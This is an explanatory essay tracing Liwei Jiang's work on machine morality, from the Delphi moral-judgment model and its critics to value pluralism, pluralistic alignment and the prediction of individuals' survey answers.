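# How Liwei Jiang's view of machine morality moved from single moral judgments to plural values

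## Delphi and the case for predicting shared moral judgment

Machine ethics is the area of AI research concerned with whether a computer can take account of right and wrong, and whose idea of right and wrong it would follow. Liwei Jiang, a computer scientist, defended her PhD at the University of Washington in May 2026, supervised by Yejin Choi, and has been a research scientist at NVIDIA since April 2026. In 2021 she led the design of Delphi, an AI system that returns one short moral judgment for any everyday situation a user types in. In later papers, some led by colleagues, she and her co-authors call for AI to represent several valid values and the views of people who disagree. How big a change that is depends on what she and her co-authors built Delphi to do, which they and their critics disagreed about from the start.

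AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers who need many human judgments often pay crowdworkers, who do small tasks online through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Chatbot makers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Delphi learned by imitation from a fixed set of labelled examples, without this feedback process.

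### From a situation to a verdict

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) merged four existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank (Norm Bank), a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. Nearly nine in ten of the examples come from Social Chemistry. Its makers gathered everyday situations from two Reddit forums (one of them "Am I the Asshole?"), the Dear Abby advice column and a corpus of short stories, then asked crowdworkers to write rules of thumb about them, such as that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. ETHICS adds short scenarios that its makers chose because people seldom disagree about them, so it leaves out mercy killing and capital punishment. Moral Stories adds brief narratives with a moral and an immoral way to act. The Social Bias Inference Corpus adds social media posts labeled for offensiveness, which Jiang and colleagues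 rephrased as actions of the form "saying that...".

The 1.7 million training examples came from far fewer separate judgments. Social Chemistry holds 292,000 rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues expanded these to roughly 1.45 million examples by adding context, turning statements into questions, negating judgments and varying the grammar, so that the model would handle different wordings.

Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN, a version of T5-11B further trained on commonsense question sets, because moral judgment often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, judging whether a child may poke a coin into a socket requires knowing what a live current does. They then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank for about 72 hours to produce Delphi. Starting from UNICORN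 worked only slightly better than starting from plain T5-11B.

A user can enter a situation, a question or a statement into Delphi. It labels a situation good, discretionary (up to the person) or bad, and adds a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a statement that contains a judgment, such as "women cannot be scientists", it returns agreement or disagreement, also with a phrase. Delphi gives one answer for a situation, whoever is asking.

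In Jiang and colleagues' lead example, Delphi returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". A filter that looked for the word "killing" would get the second case wrong, and one that treated any mention of a child as an excuse would get the third wrong. To test whether Delphi could handle context more generally, the team wrote 259 situations by hand with layers of added context. Delphi got 88.7% of them right, compared with 75.4% for the better of two set-ups of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

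### What the 92.8% measures

In the main result, Delphi agreed with crowd judgments on 92.8% of the examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the version Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, added GPT-4, which scored 79.5%. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would perform.

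Delphi's 92.8% and GPT-3's 60.2% are not directly comparable because they come from different measurements. For Delphi, three crowdworkers judged whether each phrase in a random sample was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi passed 91.2% of the time on free-form situations and 94.3% on yes/no statements, which average to 92.8%. GPT-3's 60.2% is the average of two automatic scores, 52.3% and 68.1%, for picking the right label without seeing any examples. When GPT-3 saw 30 examples first and human raters judged its phrases in the same way as Delphi's, it scored 82.8%. On this measure, Delphi led by ten points instead of nearly 33. GPT-3 with 30 examples also outscored GPT-4 with none, which suggests that part of the difference between systems was familiarity with how the Norm Bank words and sorts its answers.

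Because a majority vote decides whether each phrase passes, the number doesn't reflect how much raters disagreed. Suppose 70% of a large pool of raters would accept a phrase, and the experimenter draws three raters from the pool at random. The chance that at least two accept it is 3(0.7)² − 2(0.7)³, or about 78%. A phrase that three in ten raters would reject will therefore usually pass, and then counts as much as a phrase nobody would dispute.

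There is a similar loss in the labels. Delphi correctly labelled free-form situations as good, discretionary or bad 80.4% of the time. When the team merged "good" with "discretionary", accuracy rose to 93.5%, so about two thirds of the errors were confusions between those two labels. Their reason for merging them is fair, since eating apples is good but few people would call it a moral achievement. But "discretionary" is the only label that leaves the choice to the person acting, and Delphi had the most trouble telling it apart from "good".

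The 92.8% measures how often most of a small panel of crowdworkers would find Delphi's answer plausible. It does not measure whether the answer is right, what share of people hold it, or how raters from another country would judge it.

### Why start from examples

Jiang and colleagues said their aim was descriptive, meaning that they wanted to report what people judge to be right or wrong rather than prescribe what people ought to do. Most earlier work on AI ethics had taken a prescriptive approach, starting with a short list of principles for the machine to apply. The team had two reasons for choosing a descriptive approach instead.

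One reason to predict moral judgments rather than write down moral rules was practical: principles conflict in ordinary life, and the AI of the time could not weigh them. In "Lying to protect my loved one's feelings," the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people one loves, and neither norm includes a way to resolve the conflict. Jiang and colleagues compared this with the history of AI, in which attempts to write the rules of intelligence in logical form proved brittle and learning from examples worked.

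The other reason was that the team thought scientists should not choose a machine's moral principles on their own. Human societies have not agreed on general moral principles, so a researcher who writes some into a machine imposes a personal selection. A large set of judgments from many people on simple, familiar cases leaves less room for the researchers' own values. In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues granted that complete neutrality may be impossible and that their research had involved value-laden choices. One such choice was to add the Social Bias Inference Corpus to the Norm Bank to reduce racism and sexism in the model's outputs.

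Jiang and colleagues trace Delphi's approach to the "decision procedure" that John Rawls proposed in 1951. As they present it, the procedure starts by collecting many people's judgments about many moral situations. A theorist then looks for patterns that the judgments share, so that individual quirks and biases drop out, states those patterns as general principles, and extends the principles to new cases. Rawls never carried this out. Cognitive scientists tried small laboratory versions about fifty years later, and Delphi was an attempt at a much larger scale, with crowdsourcing to collect the judgments and a neural network to find the patterns. Unlike Rawls's procedure, though, Delphi extends the patterns to new cases without stating them as principles that people could inspect.

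Rawls himself came to think that collecting judgments was not enough, since a prejudice that most people share will survive any amount of collecting. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that ethics has to work from both ends. This is reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. Sometimes the principle gives way to a firm judgment about a case, and sometimes a widely held judgment gives way to a principle of justice. Jiang and colleagues agreed, and placed Delphi at the lower end only, as a base on which others could build. (The 2025 version adds Delphi Hybrid, which joins Delphi's predictions to explicit moral rules.)

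Jiang and her coauthors took no side on whether objective moral truths exist. If they do, the coauthors wrote, pooling many judgments might converge on them, much as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar tends to be close to the true count. If morality is a human construction, pooling shows which moral judgments a community shares. They also recognized that judgments from one country or language would produce a different model from judgments gathered worldwide.

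Delphi's makers said it had no moral authority. They described it as a research experiment and said they had not built a machine for universal moral truth. People should not take ethical advice from Delphi, they said, and humans should decide whether and how any automated system uses its outputs.

### Known limits

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the Norm Bank's annotators were a narrow group, mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. This affects Delphi's answers about other places. Delphi labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, and the team counted both answers as correct. But it also applies the American default to eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka, answering "it's normal" even though people there regard it as unclean and offensive.

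The team also looked for bias by pairing 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to agree in 1.3% of roughly 8,000 cases, and in about 6% of those concerning social class and wealth. The overall failure rate fell to 0.2% when the sentences used "should have the right" instead of "have the right". Delphi had evidently learned some difference between how the world is and how people say it should be, but a user cannot tell which of the two an answer reflects.

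Other failures had nothing to do with culture. Delphi rated practising the drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. It rated genocide "wrong", but "okay" if it creates jobs. A crowdworker would be unlikely to give both answers about genocide, so here Delphi fails even as a description of crowdworkers' moral judgments.

### The objection: a prediction that prescribes

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) responded to the first version of the Delphi paper within weeks, in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They accepted that the Norm Bank might serve descriptive ethics if it were truly representative, but they objected to a system that generates moral judgments for whatever anyone types in. Because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, they argued, such a system sets norms whatever its makers intend. To support this, they noted that Jiang and her co-authors had marked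 some of Delphi's outputs as "approximately correct", which presupposes a standard of correctness, and had named "judge" as the last of four stages in a machine ethics system.

Talat and colleagues argued that variety in the training data, a strength when a model describes moral views, becomes a defect once its output prescribes conduct. A description of a society can include contradictory judgments, but a standard of conduct cannot. They called conflicting judgments "incommensurable" for prescriptive purposes, meaning that no common measure exists by which to merge them. On their account, praising a moral model for the diversity of the judgments it generalizes from amounts to asking for a model that contradicts itself.

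Talat and colleagues also objected to averaging itself. In 1907 Francis Galton reported on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the mean of all the guesses fell very close to the truth. Averaging worked there because the ox has a true weight, and Talat and colleagues held that treating morality the same way is a category error. The common view can be a bad guide, they argued, as with prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in parts of Europe today, and the acceptance of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States. People changed such views by contesting them in public. A model that returns the prevailing opinion as a verdict produces what Talat and colleagues called "populism without democracy". People have no one to argue with or hold responsible, because the crowdworkers who supplied the original judgments neither control the model's new ones nor know about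 them.

### The 2022 replies, and whether they work

Jiang and colleagues answered these points in a July 2022 revision of their paper. In response to the charge that Delphi was prescribing morality, they compared it to the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked thousands of people for their moral views and published the dominant answers by country. The survey's staff report norms without endorsing them, and readers do not take the results as orders. Jiang and colleagues argued that Delphi's outputs can be read the same way, and that moving from "most people think so" to "so you ought to" requires an extra argument, which they did not offer.

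This is convincing as an account of what they intended. It also shows that the objection is overstated, because a report of moral opinion can contain moral words and still be a report. But Delphi's outputs, such as "it's wrong", "it's rude" and "you shouldn't", are prescriptive by Jiang and colleagues' own example. They classify "people think abandoning babies is bad" as descriptive and "abandoning babies is bad" as prescriptive. The World Values Survey names the population and breaks the results down by country, while Delphi gives only the winning answer, without saying whose opinions it reflects or how many people held them. The demo page warned users not to treat outputs as advice, but users still could not see how many people disagreed.

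The survey comparison also assumes that opinion can be reported without changing it. That may be true, but the same paper cites evidence that people are more likely to say one should avoid an action if they believe most others avoid it, which suggests that reporting opinion can change it. The public demo had received more than four million queries by then, but Jiang and colleagues do not report measuring whether its answers changed anyone's opinions.

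The team also used Delphi to guide a story generator. In one experiment the generator proposed five possible next sentences, Delphi scored each for moral acceptability, and the program kept the one with the best score (or picked at random among several very high ones). Human raters found the finished stories more prosocial than those from the strongest alternative methods, by 12% to 30% depending on the dimension. This is a sensible use, and the team can say that humans chose to put Delphi there and remain answerable for it. Still, predictions of what crowdworkers would approve of were determining what another system wrote, and no one uses the World Values Survey quite like that. The defence that Delphi is descriptive works much better when people study its predictions than when they build it into another system.

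Jiang and colleagues have a stronger reply to the objection about conflicting judgments, which they called philosophically mistaken. A finished moral theory has to be consistent, but it can start from judgments that conflict. Scientists start with measurements that disagree and resolve the differences through better sampling or better theory. Moral philosophers likewise start with conflicting intuitions, and reflective equilibrium is a method for turning these into consistent principles. If inconsistent starting points made a consistent result impossible, that would rule out most of moral philosophy as well as Delphi.

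That defeats the claim that conflicting judgments can never lead to a consistent standard, but it does not show that Delphi reaches one. In reflective equilibrium, a person gives up a judgment for a reason they can state, whereas in Delphi a judgment loses influence because fewer training examples resemble it. Jiang and colleagues conceded that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies in the way these theories require, and the drums and the genocide example support this. The marbles in the jar don't help either, because averaging cancels errors that point in different directions but not a prejudice that most of the guessers share. Rawls amended his procedure for this same reason, so the two sides agree more about the weakness of pure aggregation than the tone of their exchange suggests.

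In the 2022 revision, Jiang and colleagues also acknowledged that their evaluation used prescriptive constraints, namely the majority-vote standard and the Universal Declaration, which excluded some views. They wrote that such exclusion is unavoidable because no system can represent every viewpoint at once. As an extreme example, they noted that the Declaration forbids slavery and so excludes the views of people who support it.

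The slavery case is persuasive, but it differs from most of what Delphi leaves out. Whoever applies the Declaration rejects a view openly and on a stated ground. When two raters outvote a third over whether it is rude to ignore a friend's call, nobody has found anything wrong with the third rater's opinion. It disappears because the format has room for only one answer. For the improved model, Delphi+, the team collected at least three annotators' answers to each of 78,131 queries from the public demo and kept the differing answers in the training data, but the model still gave a single verdict. Any system has to exclude some views, but this kind of exclusion followed from a design choice, and in 2022 the team listed as an open question whether a machine could return a range of moral opinions instead.

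## Value pluralism: several valid values in one situation

Two years after their dispute over Delphi, Jiang and Talat gave a joint talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (2023), at a workshop in Singapore. In her half, Jiang argued that averaging moral opinions destroys information, because a system that keeps only the average cannot distinguish moral conflict from indifference. For example, two people may disagree about telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. One calls it bad because you should always be honest, and the other calls it good because it helps a friend. Both are neutral about wearing a blue shirt. If bad is scored as −1, neutral as 0 and good as +1 (Jiang's slides use thumbs up and thumbs down), the lie averages (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 and the blue shirt averages (0 + 0)/2 = 0.

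Jiang aimed this argument at current AI systems, particularly those trained with RLHF. In RLHF, developers use people's comparisons to give each answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. If raters split evenly because half care more about honesty and half about kindness, the gap is zero, just as it would be if they had all tossed a coin. Jiang did not apply the argument to Delphi in her slides, but it is a small inference that it applies there too, since Delphi also gave a single verdict on questions that divided its annotators.

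Reporting the variance along with the average would show that people disagree about the lie (variance 1) and agree about the blue shirt (variance 0), but not why they disagree. It would also miss conflict within one person. Someone who thinks honesty and kindness both matter in the case of the lie may be torn and answer "neutral", which gets the same score as a "neutral" from someone who doesn't care.

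Value pluralism is the view that several values can be valid at once, conflict, and not reduce to one another. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguished it from three other positions. Monists hold that every value comes down to one, such as happiness. Relativists hold that no moral system is more correct than another, whereas a value pluralist can still say that some moral views are mistaken. Political pluralists hold that diversity is good for a democracy and that different groups should share power. Sorensen and colleagues took no firm stance on which view is true. They wanted to know whether a language model could lay out the values that bear on a decision.

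### ValuePrism and Kaleido

Taylor Sorensen, then a PhD student in the same group at the University of Washington, led the project, and Jiang was second of its thirteen authors. The team filtered 1.3 million queries that people had typed into the Delphi demo down to 31,000 situations. For each situation, they prompted GPT-4 to list the relevant values (goods that people pursue, such as friendship), rights (claims that people have against others) and duties (obligations that people owe). They also had it explain each item and label whether the item supported the action, opposed it or could do either. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, contains 218,000 items and cost $1,043.80 to generate.

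GPT-4 supplied the moral content of ValuePrism and people checked it, whereas people had supplied the content of the Norm Bank. The team used GPT-4 because they found that its lists often included more considerations than their own, though they could write more accurate ones, and because hiring crowdworkers to write a dataset of this size would have cost too much.

One of Jiang's examples is "going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital". Three considerations support it: well-being, the right to access healthcare and the duty to protect one's family. Five oppose it: safety, respect for the law, the right to safety, the duty to obey the law and the duty to drive responsibly. Each comes with an explanation of why it matters, such as that the wife may need urgent treatment or that other drivers and pedestrians have a right not to be endangered. A single verdict of "it's okay"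 or "it's dangerous" would leave out the considerations on one side.

The team then trained Kaleido, a much smaller open model, on ValuePrism to do four tasks:

- **Generate** a value, right or duty for a situation. For the lie, it might produce "honesty" or "friend's well-being".
- **Rate relevance.** Honesty is relevant to the lie and economic well-being is not.
- **Rate support or opposition.** Honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.
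- **Explain** the link between the item and the action.

To make a full list, a program has Kaleido generate 100 candidates, discards those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates. For "biking to work instead of driving", it discards non-discrimination, which scores 0.04 for relevance. It also removes "contribute to a cleaner environment", which scores 0.98 but nearly repeats "be environmentally responsible".

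### How good the lists are

Crowdworkers checked a tenth of ValuePrism, and all three annotators marked 91% of the items as good, meaning relevant and well explained. Annotators could mark an item as good without sharing the value. All three also accepted the support-or-oppose label 87% of the time.

On 200 test situations, people preferred the lists from the largest Kaleido (11 billion parameters) to GPT-4's 58.3% of the time, counting ties as half. In the undated research statement *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment*, Jiang gives this as 58.3 against 50.0, where 50.0 is the level at which neither system wins. Some of the lead is explained by Kaleido's longer lists, which averaged 8.3 items to GPT-4's 7.0. A 3-billion-parameter Kaleido won 58.0% of the time when set to give about 11 items, but only 39.0% when set to give 5. Kaleido's relevance scores are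 weaker, correlating at only 0.25 to 0.31 with the share of people who find an item relevant, probably because Kaleido learned relevance from what GPT-4 happened to list.

A system built to find reasons on both sides may invent them. To test for this, the team wrote ten plainly good and ten plainly bad actions, and Kaleido produced no opposing reasons for the good ones and no supporting reasons for the bad ones. But in one of the ten randomly chosen outputs in the paper's appendix, Kaleido lists compassion and gratitude as values that support high-fiving someone because their dog has died. Twenty extreme cases are too few to rule out false balance, which is more likely in odd cases like this one.

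### What people agreed on

The team also asked 613 people in the United States, recruited to include marginalized groups, about 683 items in 100 situations. On average, respondents agreed with the items 81% of the time. About 30% of the time they said the list lacked their perspective, although many did not say what it was. Some answers, such as "do what is correct", didn't fit the categories of values, rights and duties. The team found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests.

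Liberals and conservatives did split on a few items. For "redistributing rich people's land to poor people", GPT-4 had generated the claim that redistribution might make land use more efficient, and 11 of 14 liberals agreed but none of 3 conservatives did. For "giving people things for free", it had generated the claim that people should earn what they receive, and 8 of 9 conservatives agreed but only 4 of 16 liberals did. In the slides, Jiang describes liberals as "78% more likely" to agree with the first claim and conservatives as "63% more likely" to agree with the second, but these figures are percentage-point differences between very small groups. If politics made no difference, a split as lopsided as the one over land would occur about 3% of the time, and one as lopsided as the one over free things about 0.3% of the time. Chance could have produced either split, since the authors picked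 both as extremes from 683 items.

Broad agreement is compatible with pluralism, even though it leaves less disagreement to represent. Participants judged one consideration at a time. Two people can agree that honesty counts against the lie and that the friend's feelings count in favour, and still decide differently because they weigh the two differently. If several values are valid for everyone, we would expect wide agreement on the list. The result counts more against the cruder view that each social group has its own set of values.

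This agreement doesn't establish value pluralism, though. A monist who thinks honesty and kindness matter only because they make people happier would expect the same agreement. To find out where people disagree, the team would have had to ask them how they ranked the considerations or what they would do. The null result is also weaker than it looks, because the tests compared each group's overall rate of agreement. An item that liberals favour and one that conservatives favour cancel out in that rate, just as the two opinions about the lie do in Jiang's example.

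Better evidence links conflicting values to human disagreement. The team turned Kaleido's lists into a prediction about each action by weighting every item's support or opposition by its relevance and adding up the results. They measured the prediction's entropy, which is high when probability is spread over several answers. An even split between "supports" and "opposes" has an entropy of 1 bit, while complete confidence in "either" has 0, so entropy can distinguish the lie from the blue shirt where the average can't. Entropy was higher for scenarios that another dataset classed as ambiguous, and for actions on which crowdworkers expected people to disagree. The team had not trained Kaleido to predict ambiguity or disagreement. High entropy suggests that people will differ over an action, but it doesn't show how many will take each side.

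### Three kinds of pluralism

Listing values is one way for a model to be pluralistic. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways. Sorensen again led the work, and Jiang was one of twelve authors. The definitions apply to any language model and any question, such as "Is it okay to lie to protect a friend's feelings?"

A model has Overton pluralism if it answers a question with all the reasonable answers and only those. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Asked about the lie, the model would explain in one reply why some people put honesty first and why others would spare the friend.

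With steerable pluralism, a model can faithfully answer from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a philosophy or a value. The output is M(x, a), where a is the chosen perspective. In the case of the lie, the answer is no under a strict duty of honesty, but it may be yes if the friend's happiness comes first. The model should be able to give both answers without reverting to a single default view.

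Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers vary in the same proportions as those of a given population. If 60% of adults in some country think the lie is okay, a model asked about it many times should call it okay about 60% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd for giving advice, since the answer any one user got would depend on chance.

These aims can conflict. A model that always sets out both sides of the lie has Overton pluralism, but it will not match a population in which most people simply say yes or no. Distributional pluralism also differs somewhat from value pluralism because it concerns which opinions are common rather than which values are valid, and a common opinion may be a prejudice. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledged that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat harmful views in proportion to their popularity, and suggested limiting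 it to reasonable answers.

### Whether alignment training narrows the answers

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* hypothesizes that standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. Learning to predict text written by many people rewards a model for giving each continuation as often as those people do. RLHF instead rewards the answer that raters score highest, so a model does best by giving that answer every time. In the lecture *Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen (2025) illustrated this with models that almost always choose 7 when asked for a random number.

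To test the hypothesis, the team compared people's answers to an international opinion survey and a 120-question personality inventory with the answers of models before and after alignment training. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For scale, the distance between American and Japanese answers to the opinion survey was 0.26.

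| Model | Distance from US survey answers, before → after | Distance from personality answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Almost every model's answers moved further from people's answers after training. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questions, but the team advised caution about that result because they could not confirm that the two versions were the same model before and after training. Greater distance alone does not mean a narrower spread, but the team also found that entropy fell. Even before training, every model was further from American opinion than Japanese opinion was.

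Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found a gain alongside this loss. They sampled five answers to each of 434 contested questions from Llama 2 before and after alignment training. The trained model's answers resembled one another more, but many more of them gave both sides, whereas the untrained model usually said yes or no. A user who asks once may therefore see more views from the trained model. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this gain is limited. It scored eight models between 0.35 and 0.41 for coverage of viewpoints, where 1.0 would be complete.

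*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which Jiang co-wrote, tested steerable pluralism in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. The researchers gave each model examples of, say, one person's opinions and asked it to predict the next. Instruction-tuned versions were significantly less accurate than the originals in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. So the evidence that training narrows answers has held up on newer models, at least for matching populations and adapting to examples. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

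### Who decides what counts

Jiang listed Kaleido's limits in her talk. GPT-4 wrote the data, so Kaleido can take on GPT-4's biases. The data are only in English, so they probably fit the values of English-speaking countries better. She also said Kaleido was for research, not advice. Using more languages and human authors would reduce some of these problems, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a value and which answers are reasonable.

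In the speeding example, the result depends on how someone divides up the values, even if the values themselves stay the same. If every item has equal weight, the count is five to three against speeding. But safety, the right to safety and the duty to drive responsibly could count as one consideration, and so could respect for the law and the duty to obey it. With those items merged, the count is three to two in favour.

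The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, separates two levels of choice. First-order choices settle what a value is and how to measure it. Second-order choices settle who has the authority to make those decisions, and by what process. She warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial variety of views covers a system that still serves one set of values. She also argues that no single implementation of pluralism is correct, since insisting on one would be unpluralistic. In a 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, she said that projects of this kind often make their choices somewhat at random and with little justification. This criticism applies in part to *Value Kaleidoscope*, which justifies its use of GPT-4 by the model's breadth and low cost, though neither reason establishes the authority to decide what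 a value is.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, extends the objection with a project on images of public spaces. Thirty community organizations took part, and participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. The developers then trained an image model on majority votes between pairs of pictures. People preferred the new model's images, but many comparisons still came out neutral. Mushkani notes that "neutral" could mean a balanced trade-off, a lack of visual evidence or a disagreement, so the blue shirt problem recurs even in a project designed to be pluralistic. Mushkani proposes giving the people affected a right to contest the categories and voting rules as well as the outputs.

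A related difficulty arises when a system has to act, because the husband must either speed or not. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that choosing one action among conflicting values always takes a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human decision. Kaleido's prediction method adds values up on one scale. Sorensen and colleagues concede in the Roadmap that trading values off in this way, as most machine learning does, is incompatible with the strict pluralist view that values have no common measure. Their partial answer is to make the weighting visible and adjustable, so that a Kaleido user can, for example, set any value's weight to zero.

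On who sets the limits, the Roadmap does not try to settle to whom or what AI should answer. It proposes polling people about which answers are reasonable, requiring a minimum level of support, and showing users how much support each answer has. Poole-Dayan and colleagues applied a version of this in a survey of 1,208 Americans. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise recommends that researchers name the population, country or subgroup whose judgments define success. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), which Jiang co-authored, offers a similar defence, arguing that a system can come closer to neutrality even though full neutrality is out of reach.

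These replies answer Kasirzadeh's first-order question reasonably well, because readers can see whose judgments were included and object to them. They do not answer the second-order question, because a poll of Americans can show what Americans find reasonable but not why their judgment should set the limits for a user in Vietnam. This does not justify returning to a single verdict, since the builders of such a system also have to choose the raters and categories, and users see even less of what those choices left out.

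## Individual values and distributions of opinion

Suppose 60 of 100 people call an act wrong and the other 40 call it fine. A system that always answers "wrong" agrees with 60 of them. A system with distributional pluralism matches the population by answering "wrong" 60% of the time and "fine" 40% of the time. But its answers agree with a randomly chosen person only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), because it often answers "fine" to people who think the act is wrong and "wrong" to people who think it is fine. A system that treats all 100 people alike can't average more than 60% agreement, and doing better requires information about the person. Giving the most common view, matching the spread of views and predicting one person's view are therefore different goals, and a system can achieve one without achieving the others.

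Information about a person is usually demographic. Suppose half of the 100 people are young and half are old, and that 20 of the young and 40 of the old call the act wrong. Guessing the majority view of each age group gets 30 young people and 40 old people right, or 70 in all. It also uses age to assign the other 30 people a view they don't hold.

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) make this objection to most work on pluralistic alignment. Researchers choose the dimensions of diversity in advance, such as nationality or personality type, and sort people into groups along them. This hides the differences within each group and can turn into stereotyping. Finer groups don't help for long, since 13 traits with three levels each already define about 1.6 million groups. Jiang and colleagues propose individualistic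 alignment instead, which they call "a maximal version of pluralistic alignment". A system would infer a person's values from what that person has said, without sorting anyone. ("Individualistic" here means belonging to one individual, and has nothing to do with valuing self-reliance.)

### Predicting one person's answers

To test whether language models could make such inferences, the team built IndieValueCatalog from the World Values Survey answers of about 93,000 people. They rewrote 253 survey questions as first-person statements, such as "I feel very secure these days". The "refined" version of these statements keeps the answer options separate, while the "polar" version merges options that lean the same way, leaving most questions with two choices.

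The model reads 50 to 200 statements from one person, then predicts that person's answers to 39 other questions in 13 areas, including religion, migration and economics. The team held out 800 people for this test and ran it with three sets of 39 questions.

| Method | Correct, polar answers | Correct, refined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
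| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 50 value statements | 60.6% | – |
| GPT-4o, 200 value statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Best trained model | 74.7% | 60.6% |

On the polar answers, the 200 statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy by almost nine points. But giving the survey's most common answer each time, without knowing anything about the person, would have been more accurate. None of the ten models in the main comparison beat that method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest, at 64.7%.

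The statements did contain useful information, because copying the most similar respondents used the same 200 statements and got 73.7%. But both the copying method and the majority answer used other people's answers to the 39 questions, which GPT-4o didn't have. Without any information about the person, GPT-4o scored ten points below the majority answer, so its default answers often differed from the popular ones. In the opening example, GPT-4o would have to beat 60% without data on which side had the 60% majority.

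The best trained model started as Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and was trained on the answers of people outside the test group. It slightly outperformed the copying method, even though that method could search about 92,000 respondents. When the copying method could search only 1,600, its accuracy fell to 70.4%. A small model can evidently learn which values tend to go together, at least in survey answers.

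Jiang and colleagues also found that adding demographics to the value statements made no significant difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, and took this as a warning against relying on demographics. GPT-4o's results only weakly support that warning. With demographics alone, it was about as accurate as with 50 value statements on the polar answers, and five points more accurate than with 200 on the refined answers. The trained models support the argument better. A model trained and tested with demographics scored 67.4%, only 2.4 points above the majority answer, while one trained and tested with value statements scored 73.5%.

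The team also measured whether a model predicts some groups better than others. Their Value Inequity Index takes 13 demographic dimensions, such as income. For each dimension it computes the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across groups, and then it averages the 13 results:

σ-inequity = (1/13) × Σ SD(accuracy in each group of a dimension)

If a dimension had two groups, with accuracies of 60% and 64%, it would contribute 2 points. A lower index means more even accuracy. One version of GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were both right 63.7% of the time, but their indexes were 2.87 and 1.94. Training reduced the smaller Llama's index from 2.97 to 2.22, with the largest regional gain in South America, where the untrained model had done worst. The index must be read alongside accuracy, because a model that guessed at random for everyone would have an index close to zero.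 The index also uses the demographic groups again, but only to check a model's predictions.

### Two uses of the World Values Survey

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues cited the same survey to defend Delphi's reporting of dominant opinions. At the time, they wanted to capture the patterns that many people share and abstract away personal idiosyncrasies. IndieValueCatalog keeps each respondent's answers together and makes those idiosyncrasies the target of prediction.

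Both uses of a survey are legitimate, and they are compatible. Judging by the 65.0% figure, a system that gave every respondent the most common answer would contradict them about one time in three. The rate is probably lower for Delphi's everyday situations, because people disagree less about running a blender at 5am than about religion or politics.

### Results since 2024

The models in Jiang's test are now two years old or more, and later studies disagree about how much personal information helps.

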